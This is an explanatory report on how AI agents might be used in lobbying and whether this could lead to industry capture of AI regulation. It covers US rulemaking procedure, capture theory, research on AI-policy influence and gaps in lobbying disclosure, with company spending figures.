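# AI agents in lobbying and the risk of industry capture of AI regulation

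## How AI rules are made and where lobbyists and AI agents enter

Lobbying is the attempt to influence public officials' decisions on behalf of a company, trade group, charity or other interest. It includes meetings and phone calls, but much of it is paperwork, such as reading bills, drafting amendments, writing to legislators and filing comments on proposed regulations. US disclosure law defines lobbying more narrowly, leaving out most comments filed in a public rulemaking. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as search, databases and email. In agentic lobbying, AI agents do most of the work, while people set the goals and approve some or all of the output.

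Wealthy companies, including AI developers, could run many AI lobbying agents at once to influence rules, including the rules for AI itself. Scholars call it regulatory capture when an industry causes a lasting tilt in its own regulation, in its favour and at the public's expense. Whether agents could produce capture depends first on procedure, because a piece of writing can change a rule only at certain points in the process.

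### One rule, from statute to court

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and federal agencies fill in the detail with rules, also called regulations, which bind companies much as statutes do. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual method, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, and must consider them before it issues the final version. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a case unrelated to AI, the U.S. Supreme Court put on hold an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state lines because the agency had not answered a comment.

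The statute was the Clean Air Act, which makes each state write a plan for meeting federal air standards without polluting its neighbours' air. In 2015 EPA lowered the ozone limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion, and the states had to write new plans. Outsiders can also prompt an agency to start a rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists petitions and lawsuits from companies and interest groups among the triggers, and the U.S. Code gives any interested person the right to petition for a new rule, a change or a repeal. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that a conservative group had recently done something similar by asking the Federal Communications Commission to loosen its limits on political robocalls, including calls with AI-generated voices. The commission put the request out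 for public comment on a short timetable, which favours whoever can draft quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026), published on 8 October, reported that a ruling could come as soon as late that month.

An agency that does not yet know what it wants to propose often publishes a request for information, which asks for public input before any rule exists. An advance notice of proposed rulemaking is a more formal version. The replies go into a docket, the public file that holds the agency's documents and everything people send in about them. EPA worked from state plans in the ozone case, but requests for information matter a good deal for AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 federal AI dockets at ten agencies, each of which had led to some government response, such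 as guidance, a white paper or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded 10,452 as too short to have much substance, and about four-fifths of those came from individuals. Length was a sensible filter when long comments took effort to write, but it will not stay sensible for long, because an AI system can stretch one paragraph of opinion into six pages.

A White House office reviews a proposed rule before publication, and again before it becomes final, if the rule is "significant". Significant rules include those with an expected economic effect of $100 million or more and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. Each review can take up to about 90 days, according to *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025) from EELP, Harvard's environmental law programme. Outside parties can ask the office for meetings. The SBA Office of Advocacy's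 *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024) adds that, for some proposals from EPA and two other agencies, a panel of small businesses meets before the public sees any text. A well-connected group therefore has several chances to speak before the comment period opens, and Holm and Goodwin's *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (2025) cites research that finds organised interests exert extensive influence at this stage.

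EPA announced in early 2022 that it intended to reject 19 states' plans, and it later added four more. In April it proposed a single federal plan for all 23. To choose the pollution controls, it looked for the point beyond which more spending by the upwind states would improve the air downwind very little, and it calculated that point for the 23 states together.

Comment periods usually run 30 to 60 days, though agencies can allow 180 or more for a complex rule. By late June, state regulators in Missouri, Louisiana and Texas, the Portland Cement Association and an industry coalition had filed comments on EPA's federal plan. Several doubted that EPA's rejection of the state plans was lawful. Some added that if states were no longer covered by the federal plan, the best level of spending might change, and EPA would have to redo its analysis and ask for comments on the result.

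The final rule has to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the people it affects could have anticipated it. This limits what late lobbying can achieve, since an agency that wants to make a major change may have to publish a new proposal first. When EPA issued its final plan in 2023, it added a clause to keep the plan in force for whichever states remained, but did not explain why the same controls would still be cost-effective. Meanwhile, courts blocked its rejection of one state plan after another, until EPA could not apply its own plan to 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 accounted for over 70 per cent of the emissions it had set out to address.

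A company that loses at the agency can turn to Congress or the courts. Congress can strike down a major rule with a resolution that the president signs, which also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule. The remaining states and several industry groups chose to sue here, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan while their case continued. The majority thought the challengers would probably win because EPA had not given a reasoned reply to the objection about missing states. Justice Barrett, dissenting, found only one comment in a voluminous file that raised the objection, and she considered it ambiguous at best. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) uses the decision to illustrate the risks of this kind of judicial review.

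### Why an agency must answer arguments and need not count heads

The text of the 1946 Act does not plainly require agencies to reply to comments. It requires an agency to consider the "relevant matter" in them and to publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. From the 1970s on, courts reasoned that a rule that leaves a serious objection unanswered is not the product of reasoned decision-making. In 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court stated in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* that the Act requires agencies to consider and respond to significant comments. This duty slows rulemaking, but Levin defends it because it makes agencies better informed and shows that they gave the comments the required consideration.

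A comment is usually considered significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require the agency to change the rule. Agencies may ignore points that are obscure, purely speculative, or buried in a long advocacy document, but the line between these and significant comments is hard to see. Levin describes two appeals courts that disagreed about the same comment, a land conservancy's warning about a tax regulation. One held that the Treasury had answered it too briefly, and the other held that it needed no answer. Because an agency's lawyers cannot know in advance which judge they will get, the cautious course is to answer nearly everything, which gives some power to anyone who can produce many plausible objections.

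An agency may not base a final rule on how many comments support it and how many oppose it, according to the Office of the Federal Register. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says in its tips for commenters that "The comment process is not a vote". Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and an agency's job is to carry out a statute based on the rulemaking record.

People disagree about whether the number of comments on a proposed rule should matter. During litigation over the Clean Power Plan, a climate rule, the first Trump administration argued that the number of comments helped to show that the rule raised a "major question", the kind that courts want Congress to settle itself. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2021) calls that position untenable, partly because computers can generate comments. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy,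 Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* argues that comments from individuals usually give detailed reasons, and that borrowing a group's wording is no worse than paying a professional to draft a comment. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, expressly leaves open how much weight the numbers should have.

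Under current law, someone with many AI agents has much more to gain from filing fifty different technical objections than ten thousand copies of one letter, because a court might later call any one of those objections significant. Organised interests already work this way without AI. Holm and Goodwin describe very large submissions that appear to aim at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

### Routes with no duty to respond

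Much AI policy never goes through full rulemaking. Agencies may issue policy statements and interpretive guidance without notice and comment, and they must consider comments only where the Act requires notice. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Under the statement, developers who alter a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws without clearly disclosing it could face legal risk, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). The proposal still drew comments. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the commission to withdraw it in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. But such a statement generally lacks the force of law, and the agency does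 not owe commenters a reasoned reply, as EPA did when its plan failed for lack of one. The same is true of a request for information.

In a state legislature, a member introduces a bill, a committee hears testimony and votes on amendments, both chambers pass the same text (Nebraska has only one chamber), and the governor signs or vetoes it. The changes that matter often arrive as a committee amendment, which sometimes replaces the whole bill and which staff may have put together in days from wording that lobbyists supplied. Nobody has to explain why they were persuaded by one letter and not another. Lobbyists can gain a lot by sending usable text to the right member at the right time, and an AI agent that reads every amendment on the day it appears could help them do so.

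In the European Union, the Commission drafts legislation, usually after a public consultation, and the Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt it. The AI Act of 2024 was adopted this way, but it leaves much of the detail to later documents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models over several rounds of written feedback from companies, academics and civil society. For high-risk systems, European standards bodies write technical standards in committees where industry engineers hold many of the seats. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Outsiders can submit text at each of these stages. Commenters generally cannot have an EU measure annulled because the Commission did not answer their argument, so compared with Washington, lobbyists gain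 less from filling the record with arguments and more from regularly attending drafting meetings.

### Three degrees of automation

"AI lobbying" can mean very different amounts of machine work, and evidence about one kind does not carry over to the others.

In the simplest case, a person uses a chatbot to draft a comment. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, written when ChatGPT was new, gives the example of someone asking it for a comment in favour of a fireworks safety rule, arguing that fireworks frighten small children and pets. The person decides what to argue and where to send the comment, and the chatbot saves some typing. Brookings reads the Administrative Procedure Act as allowing this, because the Act requires only that a person submit the comment, not that a person draft it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is less sure, and thinks that computer-generated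 comments may raise legal issues because the Act invites comments from "interested persons".

At the middle degree, an agent finds the bill or docket, works out what is at stake for the client, and drafts a filing that a person must approve before it goes out. Nay's *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* describes an early version. Nay gave GPT-3.5 the summary of a congressional bill and a company's description of its own business. The model judged whether the bill was relevant to the company and, if it was, wrote to the bill's sponsor asking for changes. Its relevance judgments were right in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases, against 70.9 per cent for always answering no. Its sample letter, for a drug company, warmly supported a bill to make Medicare negotiate drug prices, which most drug companies would not want their lobbyist to do. Models have improved enormously since, but the letter shows the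 kind of mistake a human reviewer is there to catch. Review also limits how many filings can go out, since someone who spends ten minutes checking each draft gets through 48 in an eight-hour day.

At the far end, many agents run at once and people check only a sample. Volume then depends on computing budgets and the receiving system's limits. When Brookings described Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, its web form had a test to block bots and its automated channel had a cap of 500 submissions an hour. At that cap, a sender could file 12,000 comments in a day, not far short of everything Tran and colleagues collected from 40 AI dockets. Nay expected a gradual shift towards this end, with people overseeing less and less of the work. The shift would be hard to spot from outside, since a manager who clicks "approve" without reading has already moved from the middle degree to the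 last.

### What capture by agents would require

The claim that AI agents could help industry capture the regulation of AI breaks into three conditions, and all of them have to hold.

Rich companies must be able to get something from agents that their opponents cannot, whether through more computing power, better private data, or staff and contacts who can put the output to use. A chatbot subscription doesn't give them this advantage, because everyone can buy one, and Nay thought cheap drafting might help non-profits and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations.

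The output must also change what officials do. The ozone case shows that a written objection can stop a rule, but people could do that long before agents existed. Evidence of the agents' influence would be a proposal that officials changed, delayed or abandoned because of the agents' work.

Finally, the result has to harm the public. Companies are sometimes right that a rule is badly drafted, and Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show not only that a company asked for a change and got it, but also what the public lost, such as a safety test or the ability to sue over a harm.

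## What regulatory capture means and how to recognise it

Scholars disagree about how an industry gains control over its own regulation, and AI agents would strengthen some of the proposed routes to capture while doing little for others. An agent can write a hundred pages of technical objections overnight, but it cannot deliver votes or socialise with regulators.

### Routes to capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. Economists and policymakers at the time commonly assumed that regulation served the common good, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Stigler explained regulation through demand and supply. Companies want cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, control over rival or complementary products, and fixed prices,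 which only a government can give them because only a government can compel people. Politicians can supply these in return for the votes and resources they need, such as campaign money and party workers.

The US oil industry of the time shows why companies might prefer protection from competition to cash subsidies. The government limited oil imports, which Stigler estimated cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but it would have attracted new refiners seeking a share. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new firms.

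Stigler also looked for the pattern in state truck laws of the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads and every state limited their size and weight. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road wear can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

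The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard explanation of why voters tolerate capture even though they outnumber companies. Suppose a rule change would bring five companies $100 million between them and cost 100 million people $2 each. The public would lose twice what the companies gain. But each company stands to make $20 million, which is reason enough to pay for a lobbyist, while saving $2 isn't worth an evening spent on a regulatory docket. Each member of the public can also hope that somebody else will do the work. Companies are tempted to do the same, but in a group of five, one may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so they fit Olson's description well. Cheap AI drafting makes it easier for everyone to take part, but it doesn't change how much each company or person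 has at stake.

Regulators also need facts that only the company has. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991). In a simplified version, a public service costs a company either $80 million or $100 million to provide, and only the company knows which. A government that must have the service will offer $100 million, so a low-cost company keeps an extra $20 million. The government therefore sets up an agency to investigate. If the agency finds proof of the lower cost, the company would give up to $20 million, in money or favours, to keep that proof out of the agency's report. To prevent this, the legislature can reward the agency for findings that hurt the company. It can also make the secret less valuable, for example by reimbursing more of the company's actual costs, but then the company has less reason to keep costs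 down.

AI developers know how a model behaved in their own tests, and a regulator may not. Lobbying agents add little to this advantage, because it comes from withholding information.

The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that a regulator can lose control because it receives too much information. In her account, the agency must answer significant comments, so a company benefits from sending every study and objection it has, and it faces no penalty for length. Agency staff then spend their time on that material, while public-interest groups without engineers and lawyers find the docket too technical to follow and drop out. The agency ends up hearing mostly from one side. Of all the theories, this one fits AI agents best, because agents make long technical documents easy to produce. Researchers have begun to look for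 the effect in AI dockets.

James Kwak, another law professor, studied how financial regulators behaved before the 2008 crisis. He thought that regulators can come to share an industry's outlook without being bribed or swamped with documents. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) summarises his account as saying that officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone in their own group or social network, or of higher status. An AI agent can prepare an executive's briefing notes, but this kind of influence still depends on the executive's own relationships and status.

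### A demanding test

These theories explain how capture could happen, but showing that it did happen is harder, and people disagree on what counts as capture. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, excludes bribery and promises of a future job, which he classes as corruption. His definition would also exclude Laffont and Tirole's case of a company paying an agency for its silence.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that journalists and scholars diagnose capture far too readily. Under their definition, anyone who alleges capture must show that regulation has moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, that it has done so repeatedly or consistently, and that this happened "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

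Anyone who alleges capture must first define the public interest in a way that other people could show to be wrong. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between candidates such as what democratic majorities have repeatedly voted for and what a cost-benefit analysis recommends. In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests looking at the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for the ozone case, where the Clean Air Act set the goal, but less well for AI, where the argument is often about whether to pass a statute at all.

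Anyone alleging regulatory capture must show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's. They must also have evidence that the industry intended the shift, and that its actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Because of the last requirement, a rule that suits an industry does not prove capture. Officials may have made a mistake that happened to help the industry. A good rule can also benefit an industry as a side effect, as food safety rules do when they make people trust what they buy. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. Stigler recommended inferring a policy's purpose from its effects, and Carpenter and Moss think this advice misled a generation of economists.

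Two examples from Carpenter and Moss show how easily evidence of capture can mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the railroads' regulator. He wrote that the regulator could be "of great use to the railroads" and would come to share their view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture, although it records only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. A century later the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a limit on cotton dust once they complied with it. He concluded that they valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law could explain the limit's survival just as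 well.

The Chicago Booth podcast episode *Who Will Regulate the Regulators* describes a study of several US states that began to require five years of college instead of four for an accounting licence. Accountants' pay rose significantly. The researcher also measured the quality of the accounts, which the public was supposed to benefit from, and found no improvement. To call this capture, he would still need evidence about who pushed for the extra year and why.

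Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, is probably the closest thing to a proven case of capture. The board allowed no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article, and in 1975 a Justice Department official told senators that it favoured the companies it regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the industry's actions caused the problem.

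A standard this strict will miss real cases, as Carpenter and Moss admit. Under Wagner's theory, for example, a company may file 800 pages simply because the law rewards thoroughness. The agency suffers the same harm as if the company had meant to overwhelm it, but without intent this does not count as capture. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that industry influence produce an outcome against the public interest. AI agents might make intent easier to prove, however, because a company has to tell an agent what to achieve, usually in writing. An instruction to win an exemption would be better evidence than Olney's letter, if an investigator could obtain it.

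Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when lobbying has made a rule worse but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or started again. They expect weak capture to be fairly common and advise repairing the rule in those cases.

### What researchers have counted in AI policy

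Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank staff. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer first asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy. They could add others, and said which mattered most for AI.

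| Form of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would cost the US an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that need the companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
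| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for articles, co-hosting events |
| Information overload | 1 | Many industry comments on a federal guide to managing AI risks |

Information overload came up once, though it is the form closest to Wagner's theory and to what AI agents do well. That is weak evidence about the present, because few companies could have handed this kind of work to agents in early 2024. The high counts for agenda-setting and advocacy suggest that experts thought companies gain influence mainly by framing the problem and getting meetings. Agents can supply arguments for both, but they cannot give a company access to policymakers.

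The counts measure how many interviews touched on a form of influence, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was not random, and a printed list of mechanisms surely prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think that capture had already occurred in US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding from their work that it had.

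*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles (such as officials who own shares in AI companies), market pressure, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Two team members read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found. Twenty-five articles came from a pool that researchers had shared with one another, and 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Nearly half the articles also contained an argument that justified the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

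These numbers depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that researchers had shared and in 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. The numbers also depend heavily on the annotators' judgement. On their first reading, the two annotators marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion, a reasonable method, but another team might well have settled them differently.

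The list also goes well beyond what Carpenter and Moss would accept as capture, since it includes exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding existing laws. A company that ignores a privacy law has broken a rule without changing it. Birhane and colleagues answer that when regulators let violations pass, the industry in practice operates under a different law from the written one. That is a fair point about enforcement, but supporting it requires evidence of why the regulator did nothing, which news stories seldom contain. The researchers state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and the 249 instances cannot show whether they are right.

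Neither team compared a rule with what officials would have written without the lobbying. That comparison would require successive drafts of the rule, the documents companies submitted, and some evidence of why officials changed their minds.

### Weak rules or rules that shut out rivals

People who fear the capture of AI policy disagree about what a captured rule would look like. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared that rules would be too weak, or that there would be none. Carpenter and Moss call capture that wears protections down "corrosive". Rules cost AI companies money and time, so these companies gain most directly from having fewer. They can ask for an exemption, or for a rule that puts the duties on the businesses that use a model instead of on its developer. The American system helps them, since a bill can die in either chamber or by veto, and a company that opposes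 a bill needs to block it only once. Some changes are also very hard for outsiders to notice. Interviewees described attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act by raising a single number, the compute threshold, which is the amount of computing used in training above which a model counts as advanced.

Fewer rules may be the right policy. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that existing law on fraud, defamation and negligence already covers most harms from AI, and that legislators who write special rules early are turning guesses into law. If Dickinson is right, a company that helps to defeat a bad bill benefits the public. But his case relies on somebody enforcing the existing law. A grantmaker at a technology foundation, interviewed by Wei and colleagues, recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing adverts by race, and said that enforcers had sometimes let technology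 companies break old rules for ten years because the enforcers did not understand what was happening.

Dickinson also makes the best case for the opposite fear, that large companies will use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Regulators who do not understand a new technology have to ask the companies that do. Those companies offer their own internal practices as the standard, and competitors with different systems or smaller budgets struggle to meet it. A compliance programme that costs $2 million a year is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 per cent for a start-up that earns $10 million. Dickinson's main example is California's privacy law of 2018. Legislators rushed it through to head off a stricter ballot measure and took some of the wording from lobbyists, who were trying to shape the law rather than block it. Large firms then found the costs easier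 to bear than smaller firms did.

Exempting small developers may not solve this for long. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set for today's most advanced models will soon cover ordinary ones. A rule written for the largest developers would then apply to smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

Carpenter and Moss's objection applies here too, because a cost that falls harder on small firms does not show that anyone intended it to. California's law is also an awkward example. The lobbying that Dickinson describes also softened the law, as people who fear weak rules would predict, and he accepts that the law gave users more rights. Politics does not always favour the biggest companies either. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs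 and the largest only 3.8 per cent. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. That may be true of companies that want to build the largest models, but it is much less true of small firms that adapt existing ones, for which a $2 million compliance bill could be decisive.

Others doubt that technology companies want such barriers at all. ProMarket (2021) argues that industries have opposed new regulation so often that Stigler's theory cannot explain how most regulation begins. Only three of the 17 people Wei and colleagues interviewed talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. A congressional staffer they interviewed said that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules on general-purpose AI. A think-tank executive's explanation was that AI developers had not yet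 turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect.

That reason is weaker now that the leading developers have very large revenues to defend. There are also counter-examples. Dickinson cites a 2025 letter in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recommended that the US government ban the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled, and there may be a security case for a ban, but a ban would also remove a rival. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

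For general-purpose AI in the United States, the evidence so far supports the fear of weak rules better than the fear of rules that keep out competitors. But a company may pursue both in turn. It may fight a bill while it can still win, then press for a version it already complies with once some law looks certain. AI agents could help at both stages, first by producing many objections and later by drafting precise definitions and technical standards, where barriers to competitors are easiest to hide.

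Warnings about capture can themselves be a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate warnings, because a company that wants no rules gains if legislators believe that every rule serves the largest firms. Dickinson, a law professor rather than a lobbyist, comes close to that belief when he describes the choice as one "between the status quo and whatever Google might wish the law to be". This leaves out rules that lobbyists have damaged but that still protect people, which Carpenter and Moss expect to be the most common kind.

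## What lobbying disclosures show about AI companies

A claim of regulatory capture needs evidence of what the industry did. For federal lobbying in the United States, the main public record comes from the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, which requires lobbyists or their employers to register and to report every quarter. The reports are good evidence that AI companies are spending more in Washington, but poor evidence of what the companies asked for, and they would miss most of the work that AI agents are likely to do.

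### What a quarterly report contains

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, is five pages long and much of it is blank. It gives a single figure for lobbying expenses, $890,000, which companies may estimate in good faith and round to the nearest $10,000. Under three general headings, it lists subjects such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", the parts of government OpenAI's lobbyists contacted, and the names of four lobbyists. The report does not show whether OpenAI wanted a new copyright exception for AI training or was trying to stop a bill, or how much of the $890,000 it spent on copyright.

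Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the following quarter is more detailed. It lists 16 subjects, including several numbered bills and the docket for a federal rule on AI chip exports. It includes no position on any of them, because the LDA does not require one.

A lobbying disclosure can name a subject without showing the company's position on it, which matters when the company's aims are in dispute. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) accuses Meta of trying to add a clause to a children's online safety bill that would have given the industry immunity from child-safety claims. Axios (2025) reported that Meta had named children's online safety among its lobbying subjects, but Meta could have named the same subject if it had lobbied for a stricter bill.

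### Which messages count

U.S. lobbying disclosure law is based on the "lobbying contact", which the U.S. Code defines as a spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about a bill, a rule, another federal policy, a contract or a nominee whom the Senate must confirm. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, White House staff, agency heads and political appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered, although they do much of the rule-writing.

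The statute then makes 19 exceptions, and several of them take in the written work that agents do well.

| Message from an AI company | Lobbying contact? |
|---|---|
| Email asking a senator's aide for an amendment | Yes |
| Email to a political appointee about a proposed rule | Yes |
| Email to a career engineer who is drafting that rule | Usually no |
| Written comment in a rulemaking docket | No |
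| Reply to a Federal Register notice, sent to the official it names | No |
| Public written petition for a new rule | No |
| Testimony to a congressional committee | No |
| Written answer to an official's request for specific information | No |
| Published article or report | No |

The exception for comments is sensible because anyone can read a company's arguments in the docket and learn more than they would from a lobbying report. But the docket does not show what the comment cost or whether a person wrote it.

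The exception also covers the work of preparing a comment. Research counts as a lobbying activity only if it is intended, at the time it is done, for use in lobbying contacts. If a company has agents analyse a 300-page proposed rule to write a comment, it need not report the cost. If its lobbyists later decide to use the same analysis in a meeting at the White House, the meeting is a lobbying contact, but the earlier research still isn't a lobbying activity.

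### How agents would drop out of the record

Companies have to report what they spend on lobbying activities, which include research and drafting for lobbying contacts, so the cost of software that does this work belongs in the total. But the form has no separate line for software, and the amounts may be too small to notice. Suppose a company wants 500 briefing papers for meetings with congressional staff in one quarter. If each paper takes an analyst a day, the company needs about eight analysts, who might cost $320,000. If agents write the papers for $20 each, the bill is $10,000, and the company rounds its total to the nearest $10,000. Its reported spending would fall by $310,000 while its lobbying stayed the same. An AI developer that uses its own models may not even have an invoice to report.

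An organisation has to register only if it has a lobbyist, however much it spends. The statute defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over three months.

An AI agent does not count as an individual, and using one reduces the time employees spend on lobbying. A policy manager who works 520 hours in a quarter reaches the 20 per cent threshold at 104 hours of lobbying. If the manager spends 150 hours reading bills, writing to congressional offices and meeting their staff, the company has a lobbyist and must register. If agents do the reading and writing, and the manager spends 60 hours on approvals and meetings, the company has no lobbyist, even if it sends ten times as many letters.

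A software vendor could fall outside the disclosure law in the same way, because the statute defines a lobbying firm as one with at least one employee who is a lobbyist for a client. A vendor whose agents write to Congress for 200 companies would not be a lobbying firm unless one of its own staff met the time test for one of those clients.

The biggest AI companies would still have to file because they employ full-time lobbyists. Their reports would list the same people and perhaps slightly lower total spending. Smaller companies that rely on agents could avoid filing.

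### What the companies spent

Six companies account for most of the reported lobbying spending by firms that build advanced AI or the chips it runs on. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | nearly 6 | 5.9 in July to September 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 5.3 | about 14.8 in 2024 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | about 3 | about 10.3 in 2024 |
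| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 | about 0.7 in 2024 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 | 0.21 in 2023 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.26 in 2023 |

Issue One compiled the figures for the 2026 quarter. For 2025, the Meta and Nvidia totals come from Bloomberg, as cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the Alphabet and Microsoft totals come from Issue One, as reported by Raw Story. Anthropic's totals come from Quartz (2026) and, for 2023, from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

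Meta spent more on federal lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, but its spending has barely grown since. It spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Google's and Microsoft's spending in the first half of 2026 was about level with earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Over the same six months, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million.

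The rise continued in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the investigative newsroom of the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, also reported a record but put the total at almost $6 million.

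The gap probably comes from how people add up the filings. POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the three companies' own figures total $4.4 million. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company that lobbies for itself should already include what it pays outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports counts that money twice. Ithildin, an anonymous website, appears to do this when it puts OpenAI's lobbying from 2023 to 2025 at $6.95 million. OpenAI's own quarterly figures add up to $5.01 million, which matches the total in the Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman*. Alphabet's figures vary too. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports $2.9 million for Google, while Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives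 $4.1 million for Alphabet, perhaps because the higher figure includes subsidiaries.

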